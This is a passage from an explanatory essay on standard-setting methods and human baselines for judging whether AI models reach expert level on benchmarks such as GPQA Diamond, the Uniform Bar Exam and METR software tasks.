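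In a group of ten, one person changes the observed failure rate by ten percentage points. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error rates predicted by the curves alongside the observed ones, though they acknowledge the curves come from the same small samples. The cut score is also uncertain. In the example with averages of 70 and 40 and equal groups, its standard error from sampling people is 12/√(2n), where n is the number of people in each group. That is 2.7 points with ten people per group and 0.8 with 100. Zieky and Perie suggest aiming for at least 100 people at each level.

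### Half of a contrasting-groups study

Some AI benchmarks, such as GPQA, come with average scores for both experts and non-experts. Their developers have already done the expensive part of a contrasting-groups study, which is getting both groups to take the test. But the two averages alone are not enough to set a cut score. The table shows what happens to the example above if the averages stay at 70 and 40 but the standard deviation changes.

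| Standard deviation in each group | Cut score, half are experts | Share of each group misclassified at that cut | Cut score, one in five is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 0.1% | 56.2 |
| 12 | 55 | 10.6% | 61.7 |
| 20 | 55 | 22.7% | 73.5 |

When the standard deviation is 20 and one person in five is an expert, the best cut score is higher than the experts' average. Readers can't tell from the averages alone which row applies, so developers need to publish each person's score, or at least the distributions.

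They also need to classify people independently of the test. If they decide afterwards that low scorers weren't really experts and remove them, the expert average rises and the groups look better separated than they are. They also need enough people in each group and a rule for choosing the comparison, preferably published before they test any model. A model that scored 65 would be below the expert average, above the midpoint, and above or below the best cut score depending on the spread of scores and the share of experts. Without a rule, the developer can choose the most flattering comparison.

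A completed study would also show how often the label is wrong. Zieky and Perie point out that, of the methods they describe, only contrasting groups lets organisers estimate how often each kind of mistake happens.

### Borderline groups and borderline regression

The borderline-group method uses only people whom judges consider borderline, and sets the cut score at their median score. Suppose supervisors name seven chemists who are only just, or not quite, experts, and they score 48, 55, 57, 59, 61, 64 and 90. The median is 59. The mean is 62, but it is raised by the chemist who scored 90, who probably doesn't belong in the group. Some medical schools use the mean anyway, as in the exam that *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes.

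The method is easy to explain, but few people are on the borderline, and judges tend to put people there when they don't know them well enough to decide. A wide spread of scores may mean that judges did this, that they had different standards, or that they were judging something the test doesn't measure.

Borderline regression avoids the shortage by using everyone's results. Medical schools use it for clinical exams in which students move between stations, each with a task such as examining a simulated patient. The examiner fills in a detailed mark sheet and separately gives an overall rating, for example on a scale where 0 is a fail, 1 is a borderline pass and 4 is excellent. The organisers plot marks against ratings, fit a straight line, and read off the mark at the borderline rating. If the line is 10 + 4 × rating, the pass mark for the station is 14. The pass mark for the exam is the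 sum of the station pass marks.

Treating the ratings as numbers assumes that they are equally spaced. McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories*, asked examiners to place the ratings on a scale from 0 for a typical fail to 1 for a typical excellent performance. The 117 examiners with valid answers put a borderline pass at 0.33 on average, rather than the 0.25 that equal spacing implies. Using the examiners' spacing raised the pass mark slightly at all 94 stations the researchers studied, and only one more student out of 1,191 would have failed the whole exam.

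Noise in the ratings seems to matter more. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) analysed 313,593 station results from an exam for foreign-trained doctors who want to work in Britain. Differences between examiners accounted for 16% of the variation in marks, more than the 11% due to differences between candidates. When Homer statistically removed the effects of examiners and other sources of error, the average pass mark dropped from 46.8% to 43.7%.

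Random errors in the ratings make the fitted line too flat, but it still passes through the average rating and average mark. In the example above, suppose the average rating is 2.5 and the average mark is 20. If noise reduces the slope from 4 to 3, the mark at a rating of 1 rises from 14 to 15.5. If most participants in a benchmark study were students well below expert level, the borderline would be above the average rating, and the same noise would make the cut score too low.

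*Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression* found no significant difference between the two methods' cut scores in a Korean exam with 107 medical students. But borderline regression needs many candidates, which *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* names as a key limitation for the small groups common in South African specialist exams. A benchmark with a few dozen human participants would have the same problem.

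### Sorting whole pieces of work

In the Body of Work method, judges read everything a person produced on the test and assign it to a level, such as basic, proficient or advanced. They have the level descriptions but not the scores. They usually practise on five to eight sets of work and then sort about 30 that cover the range of scores, which shows roughly where the boundaries are. If judges put everything below 46 points in the basic level and everything from 61 to 71 in the proficient level, but disagree about work in between, the cut score for proficient must lie between 46 and 61. They then sort another 20 to 30 sets with scores in that range to locate it more precisely.

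The organisers use logistic regression to find the score at which work has a 50% chance of being put in the higher level. It fits a curve of the same shape as the Rasch model:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

Here x is the score, P is the chance that a judge chooses the higher level, and a and b come from the data. The cut score is the value of x at which P is one half, which is −a/b. With a = −14.5 and b = 0.5, the cut score is 29. Cizek and colleagues give an example in which 20 judges made 360 ratings of 40 samples from a 50-point language test. The boundaries between the four levels fell at about 20, 29 and 39 points, although in the first round the judges placed some work with the same score in three different levels. A simpler method is to set each cut score midway between the average scores of neighbouring levels.

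The method suits AI tasks that end in a report, a program or a design. Such work often has no single correct answer, and its quality may depend on how the parts fit together. A legal memo can meet nine of ten marking criteria and still be useless because it relies on a repealed law. Judges who read the whole memo can account for that, while a panel estimating marks criterion by criterion may not.

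Judges can also sort a model's work along with the human samples, without knowing which is which. This shows whether each piece is good enough, which GDPval's head-to-head comparisons don't. It also tests whether the cut score applies to models. If judges regularly put a model's reports in a lower level than human reports with the same score, the marking scheme gives marks for something the model does well but experts don't value. Judges may recognise the model's style, so the organisers should ask them to guess the author of each piece after sorting it.

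This method requires a lot of expert time. If each sample takes 20 minutes to read and rate, 360 ratings take 120 hours. The method also doesn't work well for tests with only multiple-choice questions, because judges have little to assess in a list of chosen options.

### Compromises between scores and failure rates

Fixing either the cut score or the failure rate can make the other unreasonable. Cohen-Schotanus compared tests at two Dutch universities. Groningen used a fixed cut score of 60%, and between 17% and 97% of students failed, depending on the test. Maastricht used a norm-referenced standard, and about 17% of students failed each test, but the cut scores ranged from 15% to 46%. In compromise methods, judges give their views on both the cut score and the failure rate.

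In Willem Hofstee's method, from the early 1980s, judges state the lowest cut score they would accept even if everyone failed, the highest they would accept even if everyone passed, and the lowest and highest failure rates they would accept. The organisers average the answers and draw a line on a graph of failure rate against cut score, from the lowest cut score and highest failure rate to the highest cut score and lowest failure rate. They also plot the failure rate that each possible cut score would produce, and set the cut score where this curve meets the line.

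*Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts* (Park, Yim and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 15 medical professors for the Korean medical licensing exam. On average, the professors accepted cut scores from 56.2% to 69.5% and failure rates from 4.0% to 10.2%. For the 2017 exam, the line met the curve at a cut score of 61.9%, which implies a failure rate of about 7.5%. With the same limits, the 2018 cut score was 67.8% because candidates' scores were different. The line can also miss the curve. If every candidate had scored above 70%, no cut score in the professors' range would have failed the minimum 4%. Some organisers use Hofstee's method only to check a cut score from another method, as *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute* describes.

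In Beuk's method, published in 1984, each judge gives only a minimum score and an expected pass rate. If the averages don't match the actual results, the organisers adjust both, and move further on the one about which the judges disagreed more. Suppose the judges want a cut score of 60% and expect 80% of candidates to pass, with standard deviations of 4 and 8 points. At that cut score only 60% would actually pass, and lowering it by a point would let another 2% pass. The organisers adjust both figures along a line with a slope of 8/4, or 2, so they solve 80 + 2d = 60 − 2d, where d is the change in the cut score. This gives d = −5, so the cut score becomes 55% and the pass rate 70%. If the judges had agreed more closely on the cut score, with a standard deviation of 1, the slope would be 8 and the cut score would fall only to 58%.

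### Whose failure rate counts

A failure rate needs a group of test takers, and a single model isn't a group. Running the model 100 times and counting the failures measures how consistent it is, not whether the cut score is reasonable.

The failure rate of a group of models depends on which models the organisers include, and it changes as developers release better ones. Burr, Whittle and colleagues (2016), in *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty*, tie pass marks to the median score of each year's students, assuming that successive years are about equally able. They checked this with questions that several years of medical students had answered, and found that the share of correct answers varied little. Models improve too quickly for that assumption to hold. A cut score tied to the median model would rise as better models came out, and "expert level"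 would come to mean "better than most current models".

The failure rate of human experts does have a clear meaning for an expert-level cut score. Judges could say, for instance, that between 5% and 20% of practising experts might reasonably fail the test. If experts' scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 12, the cut score would then fall between about 50 and 60. At the Angoff panel's cut score of 69 for the chemistry test, 47% of such experts would fail, more than twice the upper limit.

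When established experts take a test, a high failure rate counts against the cut score or the test, because there is already independent evidence that the experts are competent. The 1999 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* state that organisers of credentialing exams should not adjust the pass level to control how many people pass. This is an objection to using failure rates at all, but it has less force for established experts because the rule protects candidates of unknown competence from quotas.

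## Choosing the people to compare with

Experts' failure rate and average score on a test both depend on which experts take it. Changing the comparison group changed the model's rank in the chemistry example, and it also changes GPT-4's rank on the American bar exam.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, scoring in the top 10% of test takers. It scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the essays, for a total of 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, investigated which test takers GPT-4 had beaten.

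The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The researchers who ran the simulation mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. Illinois then had its own similar exam, and Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 sitting puts a score of about 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. On the uniform exam's scale, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

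The table shows GPT-4's estimated percentile in four groups of candidates.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures come from the Illinois charts. No chart existed for the other two groups, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to have about the same mean and spread, so the mean for the whole exam should be about 287.6. To estimate the standard deviation, σ, Martínez used the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

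σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal curve contains the observed share of failures. The published percentiles imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 34. GPT-4's score is then 0.31 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than 62% of a normal distribution.

For the comparison with people who passed, Martínez removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark. On the same curve, about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270, so the share of the remaining candidates whom GPT-4 beat is:

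(0.62 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.46

This fits the 45th percentile in the results of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* better than the 48th percentile in its abstract.

The estimates for the two halves of the exam are rougher. Martínez calculated them using the standard deviation for all July candidates, about 23% of whom are repeaters. Repeaters average 16 points less than first-time candidates on multiple choice, so first-timers' scores are probably closer together than this standard deviation implies. That would make GPT-4's true percentile among first-timers slightly higher on multiple choice and slightly lower on the essays. For the essay comparison with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135. Some people pass with a lower essay score because they do well on multiple choice, so the estimate that places GPT-4 at the 15th percentile is probably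 somewhat too low.

The relevant row of the table depends on the claim. The people who passed are the right group for a comparison with qualified lawyers, though most of them have only just qualified. Whether passing shows that someone can practise law is a separate question. Percentiles above the pass mark mean less than on a university admissions test, because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring higher than they need to pass.

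Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the test and got nearly the same accuracy, 75.6% against 75.7%. But the score depended on the prompt. A bare instruction to answer the question lowered the scaled score to about 150, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to about 164. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

The essay score is less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they didn't report using a marking scheme or being trained to mark the exam, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland that had no published marks. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essay percentile among first-time candidates would fall from the 42nd to the 24th. GPT-4's pass is fairly secure, since its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark.

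### Who counts as an expert on GPQA

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other people answered them to check their quality. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the definition of an expert as someone who holds or is pursuing a PhD in the relevant field. That definition includes a new doctoral student but excludes an industrial chemist with 20 years' experience and no doctorate.

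These experts got 65% of the questions right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues kept questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. At least two expert baselines for this subset are in circulation:

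| People | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checkers | Full set | 65% |
| Expert checkers, not counting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | Full set | 74% |
| Expert checkers | Diamond | About 81% |
| PhD holders recruited later by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |

The benchmark directory LabIndex gives the checkers' Diamond score as 81.3%. The lower figure, 69.7%, seems to come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that its model o1 had beaten them. Press coverage reposted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* put the experts' score at just under 70%. Other sources have since confused the two baselines. The UK AI Security Institute's page *GPQA* credits the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper, and *FrontierScience*, a paper on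 a later OpenAI benchmark, does the same with a rounded 70%.

In 2024, the o1 model scored 77% with a single attempt at each question and 78% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. It beat the experts OpenAI recruited but not the original checkers, so whether it had passed "PhD level" depended on which group it was compared with. OpenAI cautioned that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

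### How selecting questions biases the baseline

The checkers have an advantage on the Diamond subset because their own answers decided which questions went into it. Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly. Two experts check each question, and the organisers keep the 42% that both got right. Those two experts score 100% on the questions that remain, while a third expert would still score 65%.

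The rule distorts the non-experts' score in the opposite direction. Suppose three non-experts try each question, each with a 34% chance of success, and the organisers keep a question if at least two of them fail. On the remaining questions, they score only 20%, which is worse than guessing. Three new non-experts would score 34% on the same questions.

Selection also changes the test itself, because real questions aren't equally hard. Suppose experts have a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, which still averages 65%. Both checkers would answer correctly on 81% of the easier questions but only 16% of the harder ones. About five-sixths of the surviving questions would therefore be easier ones, and a new expert would score about 82% on the surviving set. The checkers' 100% reflects both an easier mix of questions and luck, and only testing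 new experts can show how much each contributes.

OpenAI recruited new people, who scored about 12 points lower than the checkers. Luck probably explains much of this gap, although the groups may also have differed in ability or effort. The checkers scored 81%, so the selected questions must include some that one of them got wrong, presumably where the expert recognised the mistake afterwards.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing people who had no part in choosing the questions. The people and the model should also answer the same questions. Comparing a model's Diamond score with the commonly quoted 65% and 34% mixes two tests, because those figures come from the full set.

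Selection can bias a comparison against models too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that the builders of Humanity's Last Exam removed problems that the best models of the time could solve. This is partly why those models scored low.

The choice of baseline now matters less on GPQA Diamond because current models score well above every expert average in the table. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed three models at around 95%, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the company had stopped testing new models because the scores had saturated. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a top score of 96.4%, from an October 2026 test of Gemini 4 Argon. The expert averages don't show how many individual experts the models beat.

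### Comparing models with adults in general

Researchers who want to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) have proposed broader reference populations. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people with the relevant skill, so the reference population for writing in English is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This keeps a system from earning a high rating just by beating people who have never learned the task.

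Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people can draw, but most people aren't skilled at drawing. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults can draw well, and a system beats 20 of them and all of the other 900. It is at the 92nd percentile of all adults, which would make it Expert, but only at the 20th percentile of skilled adults, which is below Competent.

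Later accounts of the levels drop the word "skilled". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the thresholds as the portion of people that a system outperforms, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes "Competent AGI" to mean the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

Even the stricter version isn't enough to identify the experts in a field, because the result depends on who is counted in the skilled population. The 90th percentile of everyone who has studied chemistry at university might be an ordinary doctoral student, while the 90th percentile of working research chemists would be someone outstanding. The rule also limits the Expert level to about a tenth of the skilled population, however good the rest are. If the population is qualified brain surgeons, nine out of ten of them don't count as experts in brain surgery. For a task that nobody does well, such as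 predicting share prices, even the top tenth may not be much good.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a "well-educated adult". They chose an individual adult because they wanted to measure human-level AI rather than the combined skills of an economy. They explicitly leave out specialised know-how with economic value. They divide cognition into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists derived from human intelligence tests, and give each ability a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

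That makes their scale unsuitable for claims about experts. GPT-5 received the full 10% for mathematics, where the tasks range from arithmetic to calculus. This means that it can do the mathematics an educated adult can do. We can't tell from this score whether it is as good as an engineer or a professor of mathematics, because both should also get full marks.

Google DeepMind's most recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about whom to compare with. It calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in America means a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample because they are interested in the full range of human abilities. They require some education because real-world tasks often depend on knowledge that people acquire at school and as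 adults.

In this protocol, people and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The researchers then calculate what percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to design tests for the five faculties with the fewest good ones.

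A representative sample will contain few specialists, or none. If one in 2,000 of these adults has a doctorate in chemistry, a sample of 1,000 people has a 61% chance of containing nobody with one. A system could outperform everyone in the sample at chemistry and still be worse than every chemist in the country. Burnell and colleagues note that even a very representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do, and they want further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

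These populations make sense for measuring general intelligence, which is what they were chosen for. A scale calibrated to the whole world population would be even less informative about specialists. An expert-level claim needs a population from the field itself, such as people who have worked full-time in synthetic organic chemistry for at least five years. Readers may disagree with the five-year minimum, but the definition is specific enough for them to see what they are disputing.

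### What a benchmark should say about its people

Most benchmark reports give little or no detail about the people they compare models with. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For experts, it also requires their specific field and education or professional experience.

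Developers can select experts by credential or by demonstrated skill. OpenAI used both to choose the writers of its FrontierScience questions. It chose former medallists and national team coaches, who had 109 olympiad medals between them, for the olympiad questions, and scientists with academic credentials for the research questions. OpenAI says that all of these scientists hold a relevant PhD, but also that some were doctoral candidates, so even a credential needs a clear definition. Credentials are easier to check, but a medal or a record of successful projects is better evidence of a particular skill. As in a contrasting-groups study, the evidence of skill should come from outside the test.

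The report should also state whether people answered every question or only those in their own specialty. Both comparisons are fair, but they support different claims. Suppose a chemistry test covers five specialties equally, and a typical chemist scores 90% in their own and 50% in the others. Chemists who answer every question will average 58%. If each answers only the questions in their own specialty, the average is 90%, and a team with one specialist from each area could reach the same score. A model that scores 75% does better than the typical individual chemist but worse than the team could.

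A model's overall score can hide similar differences. On GPQA Diamond, with one attempt per question, o1 scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. Its overall score of 77% was above the average for OpenAI's recruits, but its chemistry score was below that average. Readers would need the recruits' scores by subject to know whether o1 beat the chemists among them.

A baseline can be the average of several people's attempts or the best of them. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in designing AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best result. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12, the better of two attempts averages about 7 points more than a single attempt, and the best of five about 14 points more. Using the best attempt is a reasonable way to set a demanding standard, provided the report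 states how many people tried each task.

Developers should treat the model's attempts in the same way. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contestants' limits of ten hours and 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal. The second result shows what the model can do with more attempts than the contestants had.

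Researchers must also decide how much time and which tools to give people. The experts in *TasteVal* had the same time and computing budgets, and the same AI model wrote the code for everyone, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That restriction makes sense for a test of judgement. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools in general, and suggest that it may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a car that has modern safety features. By the same reasoning, a chemist would get the software that chemists normally use.

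Pay affects how hard people try. *TasteVal*'s organisers paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before the task, which probably made the baseline stronger. Kwa and colleagues, most of whom work at the evaluation organisation METR, describe a less successful scheme. METR paid contractors bonuses for completing software tasks and for finishing faster than other people. On hard tasks, contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on. They had up to eight hours per task, but their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme rather than a lack of ability.

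### Contractors and maintainers

Familiarity with the task may matter even more than pay. METR's contractors were skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, but they had usually never seen the project they were working on. To measure how much this slowed them down, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the contractors with the repository's maintainers, who had written or looked after the code.

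The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On one issue, a maintainer fixed an error about a missing file in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. Both solutions were good enough to use without changes. On another, a maintainer changed a statistical procedure in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and produced code that still needed corrections. Five issues from one repository are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but the difference is large enough to matter when choosing a comparison group.

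The choice of people matters because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The models' results on the five issues were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times on these issues held more widely, a maintainer would need only about 7 to 24 minutes for the same task. Skill matters as well as familiarity, and METR (2026) notes that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its contractors.

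A company that needs a single repair to unfamiliar code can reasonably compare a model with a contractor, since it would otherwise hire one. A company considering replacing a maintainer should compare the model's results with the maintainer's. It should also give the model the project's history, since maintainers are faster partly because they remember earlier bugs.

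## When judges disagree about the cut score

The five judges who rated the chemistry test gave totals of 62, 66, 70, 71 and 76, which average 69. The model that scored 70 would have passed if Judge A, B or C had set the cut score alone, and failed if Judge D or E had. Anyone who wants to call the model expert-level therefore needs to know how much the cut score might change with different judges.

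### The standard error of the cut score

The usual measure is the standard error of the cut score. It equals the standard deviation of the judges' totals, s, divided by the square root of the number of judges, J. The five totals have a standard deviation of about 5.3, so:

SE = s/√J = 5.3/√5 ≈ 2.4

If the organisers repeated the exercise with many panels of five from the same pool, the panels' cut scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 questions, which is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the average of the whole pool runs from about 62 to 76. It is wide partly because five judges give only a rough estimate of the spread, which raises the multiplier from the usual 1.96 to 2.78. The model's score of 70 lies well inside the interval, even ignoring the uncertainty in that score. Reducing the standard error to one question would take about 28 judges. Some authors,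 including Ricker, use "standard error" for the standard deviation of the individual judges' cut scores, so readers should check which figure a report gives.

The formula assumes that the organisers drew the judges randomly and independently from a defined pool. Cizek notes that organisers often violate these conditions. They usually invite people they know who are free for two days. A panel from one chemistry department may show how much another panel from that department would differ, but it can't show what industrial chemists would have said.

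Discussion also makes judges less independent, because they have heard each other's ratings. Suppose that after a discussion Judge A moves from 62 to 68 and Judge E from 76 to 70. The cut score stays at 69 and the standard error drops from 2.4 to 0.9, even though nobody has learned anything new about how chemists perform. Ricker describes a dispute over whether the standard error is still meaningful after discussion. One reply is that shared training makes judges dependent from the start, and that private final ratings limit how much they influence each other.

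The 1999 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call for an estimate of how much the cut score would vary if the organisers repeated the whole procedure. Convening a second panel is the direct way to get this estimate. *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, 2014) describes stable results across panels or occasions as an important part of the argument for a cut score.

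### Judges, questions and their interaction

Judges' estimates vary because some questions are harder than others, some judges are stricter than others, and judges disagree about the relative difficulty of the questions. Statisticians call the third source of variation the interaction between judge and question.

Judge D's total is two above the panel's average, or 0.02 per question. The panel's average for the question about rate data is 0.40, so if Judge D differed only in overall strictness, the rating would have been 0.42. Judge D gave 0.50, and the remaining 0.08 is interaction. It might reflect experience teaching the topic or a careless guess, but one rating per judge and question isn't enough to tell which.

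Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, estimates the size of each source. Brennan and Lockwood applied it to cut scores in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (1980). For an Angoff panel of J judges and a test of I questions, the standard error is:

SE = √(σ²(judges)/J + σ²(interaction)/(I × J))

The variance among questions doesn't appear because the cut score applies to this particular test, and its questions are supposed to differ in difficulty.

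*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 120 questions by ten faculty members at a medical school in Dubai. The judges' cut scores ranged from 59.2% to 81.2%. Differences between questions accounted for 18% of the variance in ratings, differences between judges for 16%, and the interaction between judges and questions for 65%. The judges' variance was 52.6 squared percentage points and the interaction variance was 209.5, so the standard error of the panel's average cut score was √(52.6/10 + 209.5/1,200), or 2.3 points.

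The interaction is by far the largest source of variance, but it averages out over 1,200 ratings and contributes only about 3% of the squared error. A judge's general strictness affects every question, so it averages out only over judges. Doubling the number of judges would reduce the standard error from 2.3 to 1.6, but doubling the number of questions would leave it at 2.3. A benchmark with thousands of questions therefore needs as many judges as a short exam does, although each judge could rate only a sample of the questions.

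### How well judges estimate difficulty

All these figures describe how closely judges agree with each other. To find out whether the judges are right, researchers compare their estimates with real people's answers.

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. Their predictions weren't very accurate even for the whole group, and they were worse for the borderline pupils, whose performance judges have to estimate in the Angoff method. These teachers had an easier task than most panels, since they knew the pupils personally. Impara and Plake concluded that if judges can't make these predictions accurately, the validity of a cut score based on their estimates is in question.

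University teachers don't seem to be much better at judging how hard a question is. In *Are faculty predictions or item taxonomies useful for estimating the outcome of multiple-choice examinations?*, faculty members labelled questions easy, moderate or hard before an exam and were correct 48% of the time. In the Dubai study, the faculty's average estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of students who answered correctly.

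Judges also expect too much success on hard questions and too little on easy ones, according to research cited in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023). These errors can cancel out on a test with a good mix of easy and hard questions. The borderline expert in the earlier Rasch example has chances of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27 of answering three questions correctly, so the correct cut score is 1.88 out of three. If a judge's estimates lie halfway between these values and their average, 0.63, the judge will say 0.75, 0.68 and 0.45. All three estimates are wrong, but they also add up to 1.88.

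On a harder test, the judge's errors are all overestimates. The borderline expert's chances on the second test in that example were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, so the correct cut score is 30%. With the same habit, the judge estimates 0.56, 0.45 and 0.37, which raises the cut score to 46%. A model that scored 40% would fail despite outscoring the borderline expert.

Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam consist almost entirely of very hard questions, so this bias would tend to make their cut scores too high. That would be unfair to a developer claiming expert performance. It would be more dangerous for a laboratory deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because a capable model could score below the threshold and go without them. The bias might be smaller on questions outside a judge's field, since judges tend to expect less of candidates on unfamiliar questions. A panel for such a benchmark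 should first practise on questions that experts have already answered, so that the organisers can measure and correct for the bias.

Tavakol and colleagues checked each judge separately, using a method that van der Linden proposed in 1982. They found the ability at which a test-taker's expected score equals the judge's total, used an item response model to calculate that test-taker's chance of answering each question correctly, and compared these chances with the judge's ratings. A judge who compresses the scale, like the one above, would show up immediately. The eight judges, who rated two 90-question tests for medical students, were fairly consistent. *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii, found that telling judges about their own inconsistencies improved a panel as much as adding two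 more judges.

### Other panels and other methods

Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999) had eight recent medical graduates rate 146 questions from a progress test, which samples everything a medical student is supposed to learn. Fourteen people who wrote questions for the test later rated the same 146. Both panels had a good idea of which questions were harder, but they disagreed about how well a borderline candidate would do overall. The graduates' cut score would have failed 7% of students, and the question writers' would have failed 57%. The question writers also disagreed more among themselves than the graduates did, and a panel of them would have needed 39 members to bring the error down to an acceptable level.

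Benchmark developers face the same choice. The specialists who write the questions are the easiest judges to recruit, since they already have access to the test and know the answers. But after spending hours devising a difficult question, they may have forgotten how difficult it is. People who recently finished a doctorate are closer to the borderline and might set a very different cut score.

Even similar panels can disagree. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) divided 12 dental lecturers in Malaysia into two panels matched for experience, rank, gender and ethnicity, with nearly the same mix of specialties. Both panels had the same training and instructions, and rated 20 multiple-choice and ten short-answer questions, first with the Angoff method and then with Ebel's. The table shows their average cut scores.

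| Questions and method | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Angoff | 49.3% | 65.8% |
| Multiple choice, Ebel | 47.4% | 55.9% |
| Short answer, Angoff | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| Short answer, Ebel | 48.3% | 47.8% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the two panels' Angoff cut scores differed by 16.5 points. But within each panel, the judges agreed closely after three rounds and a discussion. Their totals had standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.9, which give standard errors of 1.1 and 0.8. The gap is about 12 times what we would expect from these standard errors. If the panels are treated as two independent observations, the standard error of one panel's cut score is nearly 12 points, though two panels are far too few to estimate it well. The panels had different moderators, and Panel B's judges had more experience, with a median of 21.5 years against 14. Either difference might have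 contributed to the gap.

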